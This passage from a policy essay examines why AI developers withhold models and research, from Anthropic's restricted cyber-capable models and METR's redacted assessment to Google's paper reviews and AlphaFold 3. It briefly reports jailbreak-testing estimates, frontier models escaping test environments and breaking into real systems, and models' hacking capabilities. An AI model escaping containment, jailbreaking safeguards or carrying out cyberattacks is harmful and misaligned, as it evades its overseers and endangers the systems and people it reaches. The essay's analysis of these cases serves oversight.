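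P(no success) = e^(−1,000r)

This falls to 5% when r is about one success per 330 hours. The result therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but eight people could work 330 hours in about a week. The calculation is rough because skilled attackers may succeed faster and Anthropic can fix weaknesses as it learns of them. The UK's AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test.

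Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before many people used them. The tests are better evidence that it met this aim than that the model is secure against a determined group.

| Date in 2026 | What the public could use | What selected users could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Nothing | Mythos Preview |
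| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Neither model | Neither model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

The June interruption began when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm noted that AI companies might now need ways to check their users' nationality. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, according to the list of announcements on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model this way, but customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access, three days after the launch.

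By September, selected users included life scientists as well as security specialists, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations could apply for the November versions through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. This standing application system replaced invitations to a small group of partners. The price also fell, from $25 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model.

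Anthropic did not treat the arrangement as a permanent solution. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the release and limits on employees' use of the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

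The limits on employees matter because restricting customers' access does not make a model safe inside the company. During the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from test environments, and some had broken into real systems.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits far more people than Glasswing did at first. TestingCatalog reported that it began as a limited pilot and expanded to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Members could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned for defensive work and that refuses fewer security requests. For example, it helps analysts check a program for malware without its source code.

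Users who prove their identity more thoroughly can get higher levels of access. Individuals apply through ChatGPT. Organisations apply through an OpenAI form, where applicants identify themselves, name a contact person, describe their professional use and accept additional legal terms. OpenAI says approved users still may not steal data, create or spread malicious software, or test systems without permission. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

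Anthropic puts filters around one model and removes some of them for approved users, while OpenAI trained a separate version of its model that refuses fewer requests. Both programmes are forms of structured access.

OpenAI's approach should help more small teams, which often have few other resources. It also gives people more chances to lie on an application or steal an approved user's password. The damage should be smaller than in the LLaMA leak, because a stolen password gives a criminal temporary use of a model rather than a permanent copy.

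### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on filters or approved accounts. Instead, it tried to make the model itself less capable of carrying out attacks.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, gave good reason for concern. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on a simulated company network. Given initial access, K3 completed 17 steps of an attack on average, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks, completed 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps were harder, so these figures understate the gap. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with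 attacks.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

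| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the removal | 81% |

The removal worked, but only a little. Without it, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The removal took away 9.5 of them:

9.5 / 57.5 ≈ 17%

Moonshot therefore published a model that was much better at the test than the one that had already worried two governments. The removal did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter to an attacker who has only one chance, but many attackers can try repeatedly. If the failures were pure chance, two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time:

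1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

Repeated attempts would help less if the model always failed at the same tasks, which an overall score cannot reveal.

The method probably achieved so little because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can analyze how a program works can often identify how it might fail, even if its training data included little about attacks. Hacking ability is therefore harder to separate from a model's useful abilities than knowledge of human viruses was in Evo 2.

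The new model also shares a base with K3 and differs mainly in its later training, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In that later training, Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Whatever K3 had learned about attacks may have remained in the shared base, and rewards for solving other programming problems may then have made the new model better at hacking as well.

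People with the weights can also train the model on attack material and try to restore what Moonshot removed. The 81% score does not measure how easy that would be, so a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would be more informative. The model's size offers some protection. K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so few people could run its successor on their own equipment, although a well-funded criminal group could rent the servers.

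Maier considered it unusual for a company to describe such a reduction openly when launching a model. The result was modest, but disclosing it was valuable because it gave other developers a figure for what this kind of removal may achieve.

### Unequal access and private gatekeepers

Selective release favours organisations that the developer already knows. Large technology firms received Mythos Preview months before a small software company or a foreign hospital could apply for a similar model. Meanwhile, attackers might have obtained comparable tools elsewhere. Racaniello's objection to approved readers in the bird flu case also applies, since a volunteer who maintains important free software may have no well-known employer.

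Starting with major operating system and browser companies makes sense because, as Anthropic could argue, their repairs protect everyone who uses their software. But this is a weak reason to keep the group small, since smaller organisations also run software that those companies don't repair. OpenAI's programme for individuals and Anthropic's later application system both reduce this problem. Fable also gives the general public most of the model's other benefits.

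Letting the companies choose the users is harder to justify. The non-profit IBBIS decides who receives Microsoft's protein data, while Anthropic and OpenAI run their own programmes and sell the models they restrict. The companies know the models best and can act quickly, but an applicant may also be their competitor or critic. The order in June showed that the US government can overrule a developer, but it led to a sudden shutdown and did not make the selection of users fairer.

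Johnson reports that Amodei wants Congress to let a federal centre for AI standards decide when companies must pause training. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because a company could end the pause by making its model safer. The centre could set the same conditions for every company, but it would not decide which hospitals or programmers should receive a restricted model.

### How long the restrictions bought

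Competitors caught up quickly in general ability. On 16 July, five weeks after Fable 5 appeared, Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as reaching a similar level. The government tests showed that K3 was still well behind the best US models at cyberattacks, so overall rankings made this dangerous ability seem to have spread faster than it had.

Almost seven months passed between the Mythos preview and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights, at the long end of the four-to-seven-month gap AISI had estimated for cyber skills. But the two models' scores come from different tests, and it is unclear whether K3.1 Pro matches the first Mythos model, so the true gap could be longer.

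Even a few months can be useful if defenders spend them repairing software. In this respect Mythos is closer to the screening flaw that Microsoft found in 2023 than to GPT-2, whose delayed release gave social media companies nothing specific to fix. The benefit is uneven, because a browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days, while a factory may run old equipment that nobody updates for years.

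### Outside checks

Outsiders have had limited opportunities to test the companies' reasons for restricting or releasing a model. AISI had brief access to Fable 5's safeguards before launch. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and CAISI to examine its abilities and safeguards. As Maier pointed out, nobody outside Moonshot could check K3.1 Pro's figures before the company released the weights. After the release, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model.

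Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements with the company. These are good conditions, but the policy would not require a review for a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking skill.

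Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers Mythos 5 and includes notes on unreleased models. Much of it concerns the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes, a separate question from whether a criminal could misuse it.

By November, Anthropic had also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees. They can examine a model before the public receives it. But their reports are subject to the company's confidentiality rules, and Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of its research. AISI or CAISI could check the cyber restrictions more directly by running the same tests on Mythos, GPT-5.4-Cyber and K3.1 Pro, with safeguards on and off, and publishing the results together.

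## When secrecy also serves the company

A company that withholds dangerous research from criminals usually withholds it from competitors too, and may also spare itself some embarrassment. Google's decision to keep its lip reader's code private could reflect concern about misuse or the company's own interests. Outsiders have to infer the reason from what the company says, what its employees tell journalists and exactly what it withholds.

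### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google's AI Principles reviews were meant to examine the harm its technology might do to other people. In 2020 the company added a check on research papers, which also considered its own reputation and legal position. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed this "sensitive topics" review that December. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as analyzing faces and emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

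The reporters, Dave and Dastin, relied on internal web pages, drafts, correspondence and interviews with researchers. Eight current and former employees told them the new process was in addition to the standard review, which checked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Google declined to comment.

Google warned on one internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". The dozens of listed topics included location data and home security, where a paper might well help a criminal. But they also included the oil industry, insurance and biases in Google's services, which a list meant to prevent misuse would have little reason to cover.

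Dave and Dastin described changes to three papers:

| Subject | What the draft contained | What Google's researchers published |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and a mention of YouTube | A statement that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity, with no Google products named |
| Software for understanding a foreign language | A more direct reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A softer reference |
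| Language models that repeat their training data | A warning that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The findings without the legal warning |

A senior manager had told the first paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges.

The third and most revealing paper showed how to make GPT-2 reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. The researchers generated a large amount of text and picked out passages to which the model assigned a suspiciously high probability. An attacker could use the same method to extract private information from other models. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, Google published the method but not the remarks about the law. Reviewers concerned about misuse would have worried more about the method. Google may simply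 have thought that computer scientists should not give legal opinions, but leaving out the remarks for that reason would also have protected the company.

Four staff researchers at Google, including senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the company was starting to interfere with studies of harm. Mitchell warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked appropriate research for reasons unrelated to its scientific quality.

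### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Earlier that month, Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, had left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She had written the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that training these models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and that people could mistake fluent output for understanding.

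Gebru said Google had ordered the authors not to publish the paper under its employees' names, and had fired her for questioning the order. Google said she had set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and that it had declined to meet them and accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased.

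Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal, Google held Gebru's paper to a standard it did not apply to others. But one researcher's experience cannot establish what was normal, and Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

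It is unclear from the public statements whether Gebru resigned or was fired. Google objected to the paper on grounds of procedure and balance, and did not argue that publishing it would help anyone do harm. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021, so readers could judge its balance for themselves. The case is a warning that any company that reviews research for danger before publication could use the same power to block papers it finds unwelcome.

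### Papers that wait for products

The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told Google's researchers at a meeting that February to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. Two people with knowledge of the meeting, speaking anonymously, told the Post that Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months before the meeting, using a type of neural network called a transformer that Google researchers had described in 2017.

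Google's later publications fit this account. In 2022, the company disclosed that its language model PaLM had 540 billion weights, but when it announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, it withheld the new model's size and details of its design.

The reported instruction gave each delay an endpoint, as NSABB had asked for in biology, but that endpoint was a product launch. Describing a dangerous technique does not become safer because a company has started selling it. Microsoft's researchers, by contrast, published the flaw in DNA screening after the screening companies had received a fix. Anyone judging a delay therefore needs to know what event would end it, as well as whether it will end.

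In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google had tightened its rules further. Seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, the laboratory created by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

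One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, saying it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

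Accounts from seven people are fairly good evidence that the vetting became stricter. The claims about particular blocked papers are weaker because they come from one person. If the account of the ChatGPT paper is correct, it shows how easily an outsider could misread a decision. Giving OpenAI time to fix the flaws would have been a good safety reason for a delay, but the employee said the reason was diplomatic.

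Companies are entitled to delay papers for commercial reasons, since they pay for the research. The employees in these reports described Google's reasons as competition and reputation, and Google did not need to call its policy a safety measure. Cases are harder to judge when a company gives both commercial and safety reasons.

### GPT-4 and the two reasons OpenAI gave

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report included the model's scores on many tests, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 ranked around the top tenth of candidates. But OpenAI left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

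One of the charts shows how precisely the company separated what it would share from what it would not. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance by training much smaller models and fitting a curve to their results:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training and L is the model's final error at predicting text. OpenAI chose a, b and c to fit the small models, with b negative so that the error falls as computation grows. It then extended the curve to GPT-4, which used at least 10,000 times as much computation, and accurately predicted its error. But OpenAI's chart showed each model's computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the method worked without learning how much computation GPT-4 had needed.

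That number would have been useless to a spammer. Only organizations able to train a similar model could have used it, and in 2023 those were a few large companies and perhaps some governments. So if withholding it made anyone safer, it did so by slowing OpenAI's competitors.

In the document on risks that accompanied GPT-4, OpenAI described "acceleration risk", the danger that competing developers would hurry and let their safety standards fall. This gave OpenAI a safety reason to withhold technical details, but it is almost impossible to separate from the commercial reason, because withholding them also protects OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's own launch probably did more to accelerate its competitors than publishing a table of those details would have.

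Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he said this would change as models became more powerful. His statement is better evidence than the report's neutral wording, because people have little to gain by playing down their own safety motives.

The omissions also made it harder to find faults in the model. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected that nobody could judge where GPT-4 was likely to go wrong without knowing what data it was trained on. OpenAI said it planned to give more details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name them or set a date.

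### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Alphabet, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and the new model could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code alongside its paper in 2021, but this time it provided only pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run.

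Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a free website, at first for ten predictions a day and only for non-commercial work. The website offered only a short list of small molecules, so a researcher could not use it to predict how a newly designed drug might attach to its target.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, saying that others could not test or build on the work without the code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had asked for the code during review but did not receive it. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception to their usual code policy and mentioned biosecurity among the factors they consider in such cases.

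DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, about the model's benefits and risks. But Pushmeet Kohli, who led its science research, also gave a commercial reason, telling *Nature*'s reporters that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery.

Within days of the protest, Kohli promised a version for academic use within six months. DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, when it let anyone download the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. Other groups had already begun to publish similar models, and a team at MIT released one that companies could also use.

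The restrictions closely matched Isomorphic's interests. They kept out drug companies and blocked the kind of prediction most useful for designing drugs. A biosecurity rule would more naturally focus on toxins and viruses, and a drug company is not obviously more dangerous than a university laboratory. DeepMind also changed its plans after a protest, not after any announced improvement in defences. Biosecurity may have influenced the decision, especially the checks on who could receive the weights, but commercial interest explains more of what the company did.

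### The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic redacted much of a report on how fast its research was accelerating, written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance figures, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

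METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate depends on which tests are used, and Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the missing material included an analysis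 of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration of AI R&D.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike readers of Google's recommendation paper, who could not have known that an earlier draft mentioned YouTube.

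This case is harder than the others for three reasons. First, the safety and commercial reasons for secrecy are almost the same, as they were with GPT-4. Publishing a training technique that helped a competitor catch up would cost Anthropic money. It could also increase the danger to everyone if the competitor was less careful, or if both companies then hurried. Anthropic could honestly hold both concerns, and would make the same cuts for either.

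The hidden material that METR saw is also directly relevant to whether Anthropic's research is accelerating beyond people's ability to oversee it. Redacting it keeps it from legislators as well as competitors. Google's lip-reading case was different, because the public would have learned little from the unpublished code about whether Google was dangerous.

Finally, it is unclear whether faster progress would help or hurt Anthropic's interests. It might impress investors, who could buy the company's shares from November, but it might also lead governments to regulate. So an outsider cannot assume that the redacted passages were embarrassing.

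Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

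The difference matters because Anthropic's automated research threshold includes a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's admission that it might have passed a factor of two contained no training method and no figure for computing power. It probably would not have helped a competitor build anything, but it would have shown the public that the company was less sure than it sounded. This counts against Anthropic's explanation for leaving it out, but matters less for the November redactions, which may have covered real technical secrets.

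A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on 27 November, and Anthropic refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, described the redacted material as "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

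The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of a publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Accepting the redactions was reasonable, because a company that could not redact anything might refuse to let evaluators in, and the public would then have neither the evidence nor the conclusion.

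### Signs of a real safety reason

Since companies often have several motives, it is more useful to ask whether a company would have withheld the same material if secrecy had brought it no benefit. Nobody can observe this directly, but some kinds of behaviour make it more likely. Bayes' rule gives the effect of one piece of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | safety reason) / P(evidence | other reason only)

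Evidence that a company has a real safety reason for withholding research is most useful when a company without one would be unlikely to produce it. A bare statement that publication would be unsafe is weak evidence, because a company protecting a product might say the same. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an outsider sees a 50% chance that the company has a safety reason. If 90% of companies with a safety reason would make such a statement, and 80% of those without one would too, the statement raises the probability only to 53%. If 60% of companies with a safety reason would promise to publish once defenders had made a repair, but only 20% of those without one would, that promise on its own would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

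The cases suggest five signs to look for.

**The company should name the harm** by saying who could do what with the missing material. Google did this for voice cloning when it warned that the technology could be used to impersonate people and get past voice locks. OpenAI's phrase for GPT-4, "safety implications", gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

**It withholds only what would cause that harm.** Fear of misuse might justify removing a method, but it rarely justifies removing criticism of the company's own product. Google's reviewers did the opposite with the paper on memorised training data.

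**It sets an end date or a review date.** As Google's 2023 instruction shows, the endpoint should depend on the danger, for example on whether defenders have installed a fix. A company may not be able to predict when that will happen, but it can promise to review the decision in six months.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives independent evaluators access instead. A company could make this arrangement more convincing by letting the evaluator mark each redaction with its reason, so that readers could see how many were purely commercial.

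**It applies the same rule when doing so is costly.** A company that withholds a dangerous method from competitors should also be willing to delay a profitable product that poses the same danger. This may be the strongest sign, but costs are hard to measure from outside. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, its shares rose by about 7%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay may not have caused the rise and may still prove expensive, but outsiders cannot treat a postponed launch as proof that the company gave something up. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's chief executive proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

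The table applies these signs to AlphaFold 3 and the METR redactions.

| Sign | AlphaFold 3's code, May 2024 | METR's evidence, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Biosecurity, in general terms | Faster progress by other AI developers |
| Only the harmful part withheld | No, since the limits also covered ordinary drug research | Unclear, though METR could publish its main conclusions |
| End date or review | Six months, promised after the protest | No date, but Anthropic says it is still assessing the trade-off |
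| Access for checkers | A reviewer asked for the code and did not get it | METR saw the evidence, but Parliament has not |
| Same rule when costly | No evidence, since the limits protected Isomorphic | Mixed, since Anthropic let METR publish criticism of its August report |

AlphaFold 3 does badly on most of these signs. It does best on the end date, which DeepMind set only under pressure. DeepMind's scientists would probably have released the code sooner if Alphabet had not owned a drug company, though they may still have been sincere about biosecurity.

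The METR redactions do better, mainly because an independent group saw the evidence and could say publicly that most of it was missing. But the harm Anthropic named overlaps almost completely with its commercial interest, and the wording of its August report suggests that it sometimes withheld more than safety required. We can't tell from these signs whether Anthropic would have made the same redactions if it had no competitors.

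Byrne's request is a better test of Anthropic's explanation than the first one. Publishing the evidence would give it to every competitor, while a confidential copy would reach them only if someone leaked it. Anthropic could make a leak less likely by letting a few committee members read the report in a supervised room. If it refused even that, fear of accelerating other developers would be a much less convincing explanation for its secrecy.

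## Which criteria were used, and the attempts at common rules

The authors and companies in these cases had no common test for deciding what to withhold, so each chose its own.

| Case | What they withheld | Harm feared | Stated criteria | Who decided | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Nothing in the end, though the US government asked for cuts | A deliberate pandemic | How soon misuse could follow, value for surveillance of the virus | Authors and journals, on government advice | About six months, then full publication |
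| Lip reading, 2018 | Code, data and weights, with no reason given | Covert eavesdropping | Likely use, uniqueness, scale, Google's role | Google | Others published better weights in 2022 |
| Voice cloning, 2018 | Code and models | Impersonation, fooling voice locks | Quality of the copies, need for clean recordings | Google | Microsoft sold a similar tool by 2021 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger models, training code and data | Fake news, spam, abuse | Ease of use, how soon others would catch up, signs of misuse | OpenAI | Six months until students released a copy |
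| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Code and weights | Biological misuse, in general terms | Expert advice on risk, Isomorphic's business | Google DeepMind | Six months |
| Redesigned toxins, 2023–25 | Protein sequences and code | Evading DNA screening | What each item adds to free tools | Authors and *Science*; IBBIS vets applicants | Still restricted |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Some viruses, left out of the training data | Design of dangerous viruses | Which organisms a virus infects | Arc Institute and collaborators | Others partly restored the ability within a year |
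| Quantum circuits, 2026 | The circuits | Theft of cryptocurrency | Whether details help attackers more than defenders | Google, after consulting the US government | About two months |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model, except for about 40 organisations | Large-scale cyberattacks | Hacking skill, time for defenders to make repairs | Anthropic | Two months until a similar model with filters was public |

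Several criteria recur in different words. One is the severity of the possible harm, which NSABB included among its signs of a dangerous flu paper and which AI companies build into their capability thresholds. Severity has rarely decided a case by itself. The bird flu papers were published in full, although their possible harm was perhaps the worst in the table. OpenAI took nine months to release a model whose most likely harms were spam and fake news.

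Microsoft's team judged the redesigned toxins by their marginal risk. Google asks whether a technology is unique, which is nearly the same test.

Decision-makers also ask how much skill and money an attacker would need. NSABB treated a low requirement as a reason to restrict publication, so a high one should favour publishing. Yet Google withheld quantum circuits that only an organisation with an enormous budget could use, because it worried that defenders would be slow to respond.

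Usefulness to defenders mattered most when they had something to fix, such as DNA screening software or a web browser. Reversibility was the criterion stated least often, though it probably influenced the companies that kept their model weights private in 2026.

### Similar facts, different decisions

Shevlane and Dafoe compare GPT-2 with Grover, which appeared a few months later. The largest versions of the two models had about the same number of weights, and both teams worried about machine-written news. OpenAI withheld its training code. Grover's developers published theirs and argued that defenders needed strong generators because the best detector of Grover's text was Grover itself. Both positions were reasonable, but the release of Grover's code shortened the delay OpenAI gained by withholding its own, because the students who copied GPT-2 started from Grover's code.

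Microsoft also made opposite decisions about voice cloning. It kept VALL-E 2 private in 2024 but published VibeVoice 14 months later, and it has not explained what changed. Better cloning tools were on sale by then, which lowered the marginal risk, but Microsoft soon withdrew VibeVoice's code because of misuse.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing research can increase misuse or reduce it, because attackers and defenders read the same papers. The argument of Shevlane and Dafoe amounts to comparing two quantities:

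change in misuse = harm attackers add by using the paper − harm defenders prevent by using it

Attackers gain little from publication if they would have discovered the result anyway or lack the skill and equipment to use it. Publication also does little for defenders if no adequate defence exists, or if they cannot get it to everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw after a short delay often helps defenders more than attackers. The flaw is already in the product, so a criminal may find it without help, and the vendor can normally send a fix to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the same may not hold for AI.

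An AI paper often describes a new ability rather than a flaw in one product, so attackers are less likely to have it already. There may also be no vendor to warn. As Partnership on AI points out, fake video exploits human eyesight, which nobody can patch. A researcher could instead alert people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be building one. Checking such claims takes time and invites complaints about gatekeeping.

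Some AI research, such as Mythos Preview and the redesigned toxins, resembles the software case because it gave defenders something specific to repair. Lip reading is at the other extreme, with little or nothing for them to repair. Voice cloning is in between, because people cannot improve their hearing but a bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity.

This comparison leaves out all benefits unrelated to preventing misuse. If only attack and defence counted, Google should probably not have published its lip-reading paper. But the case for publishing rested on the benefit to patients who cannot speak, and their interests have to be weighed separately.

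### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a study of the dangers of open weights should show what those weights add to the dangers people already face. They break this into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
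3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't by itself show that open models increased it.

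Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and unskilled users could then run the result on a laptop or phone. Recalling such models was no longer feasible, so the best remaining defence was to act against specialised versions and the sites that spread the pictures. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could also use the new models.

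The cybersecurity judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Mythos Preview and the open-weight Kimi K3 had put that judgment in doubt. The assumption about access has partly held, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose a fraudster deceives 10 of every 1,000 targets with ordinary tools, 14 with the best existing open model and 15 with a new one. The new model adds one victim compared with the existing model and five compared with ordinary tools. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including release through an API, where safeguards can also fail. A developer that chooses its own baseline has an incentive to pick the one that makes its model look safest.

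They say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves open what to do while the evidence is missing, which is where people disagree most. Supporters of openness tend to want proof of added harm before anyone restricts a model, while supporters of restraint want the developer to show first that the harm is small. The evidence is still limited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, and recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

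### The case for openness

The first premise is that science depends on access. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire the models they run as services, so other researchers can't repeat experiments on them. They add that safety filters interfere with legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including their abusive posts. This is a good argument for making openness the default, and few supporters of restraint dispute that. It doesn't show that every result should be public. Some research also needs the training data as well as the weights.

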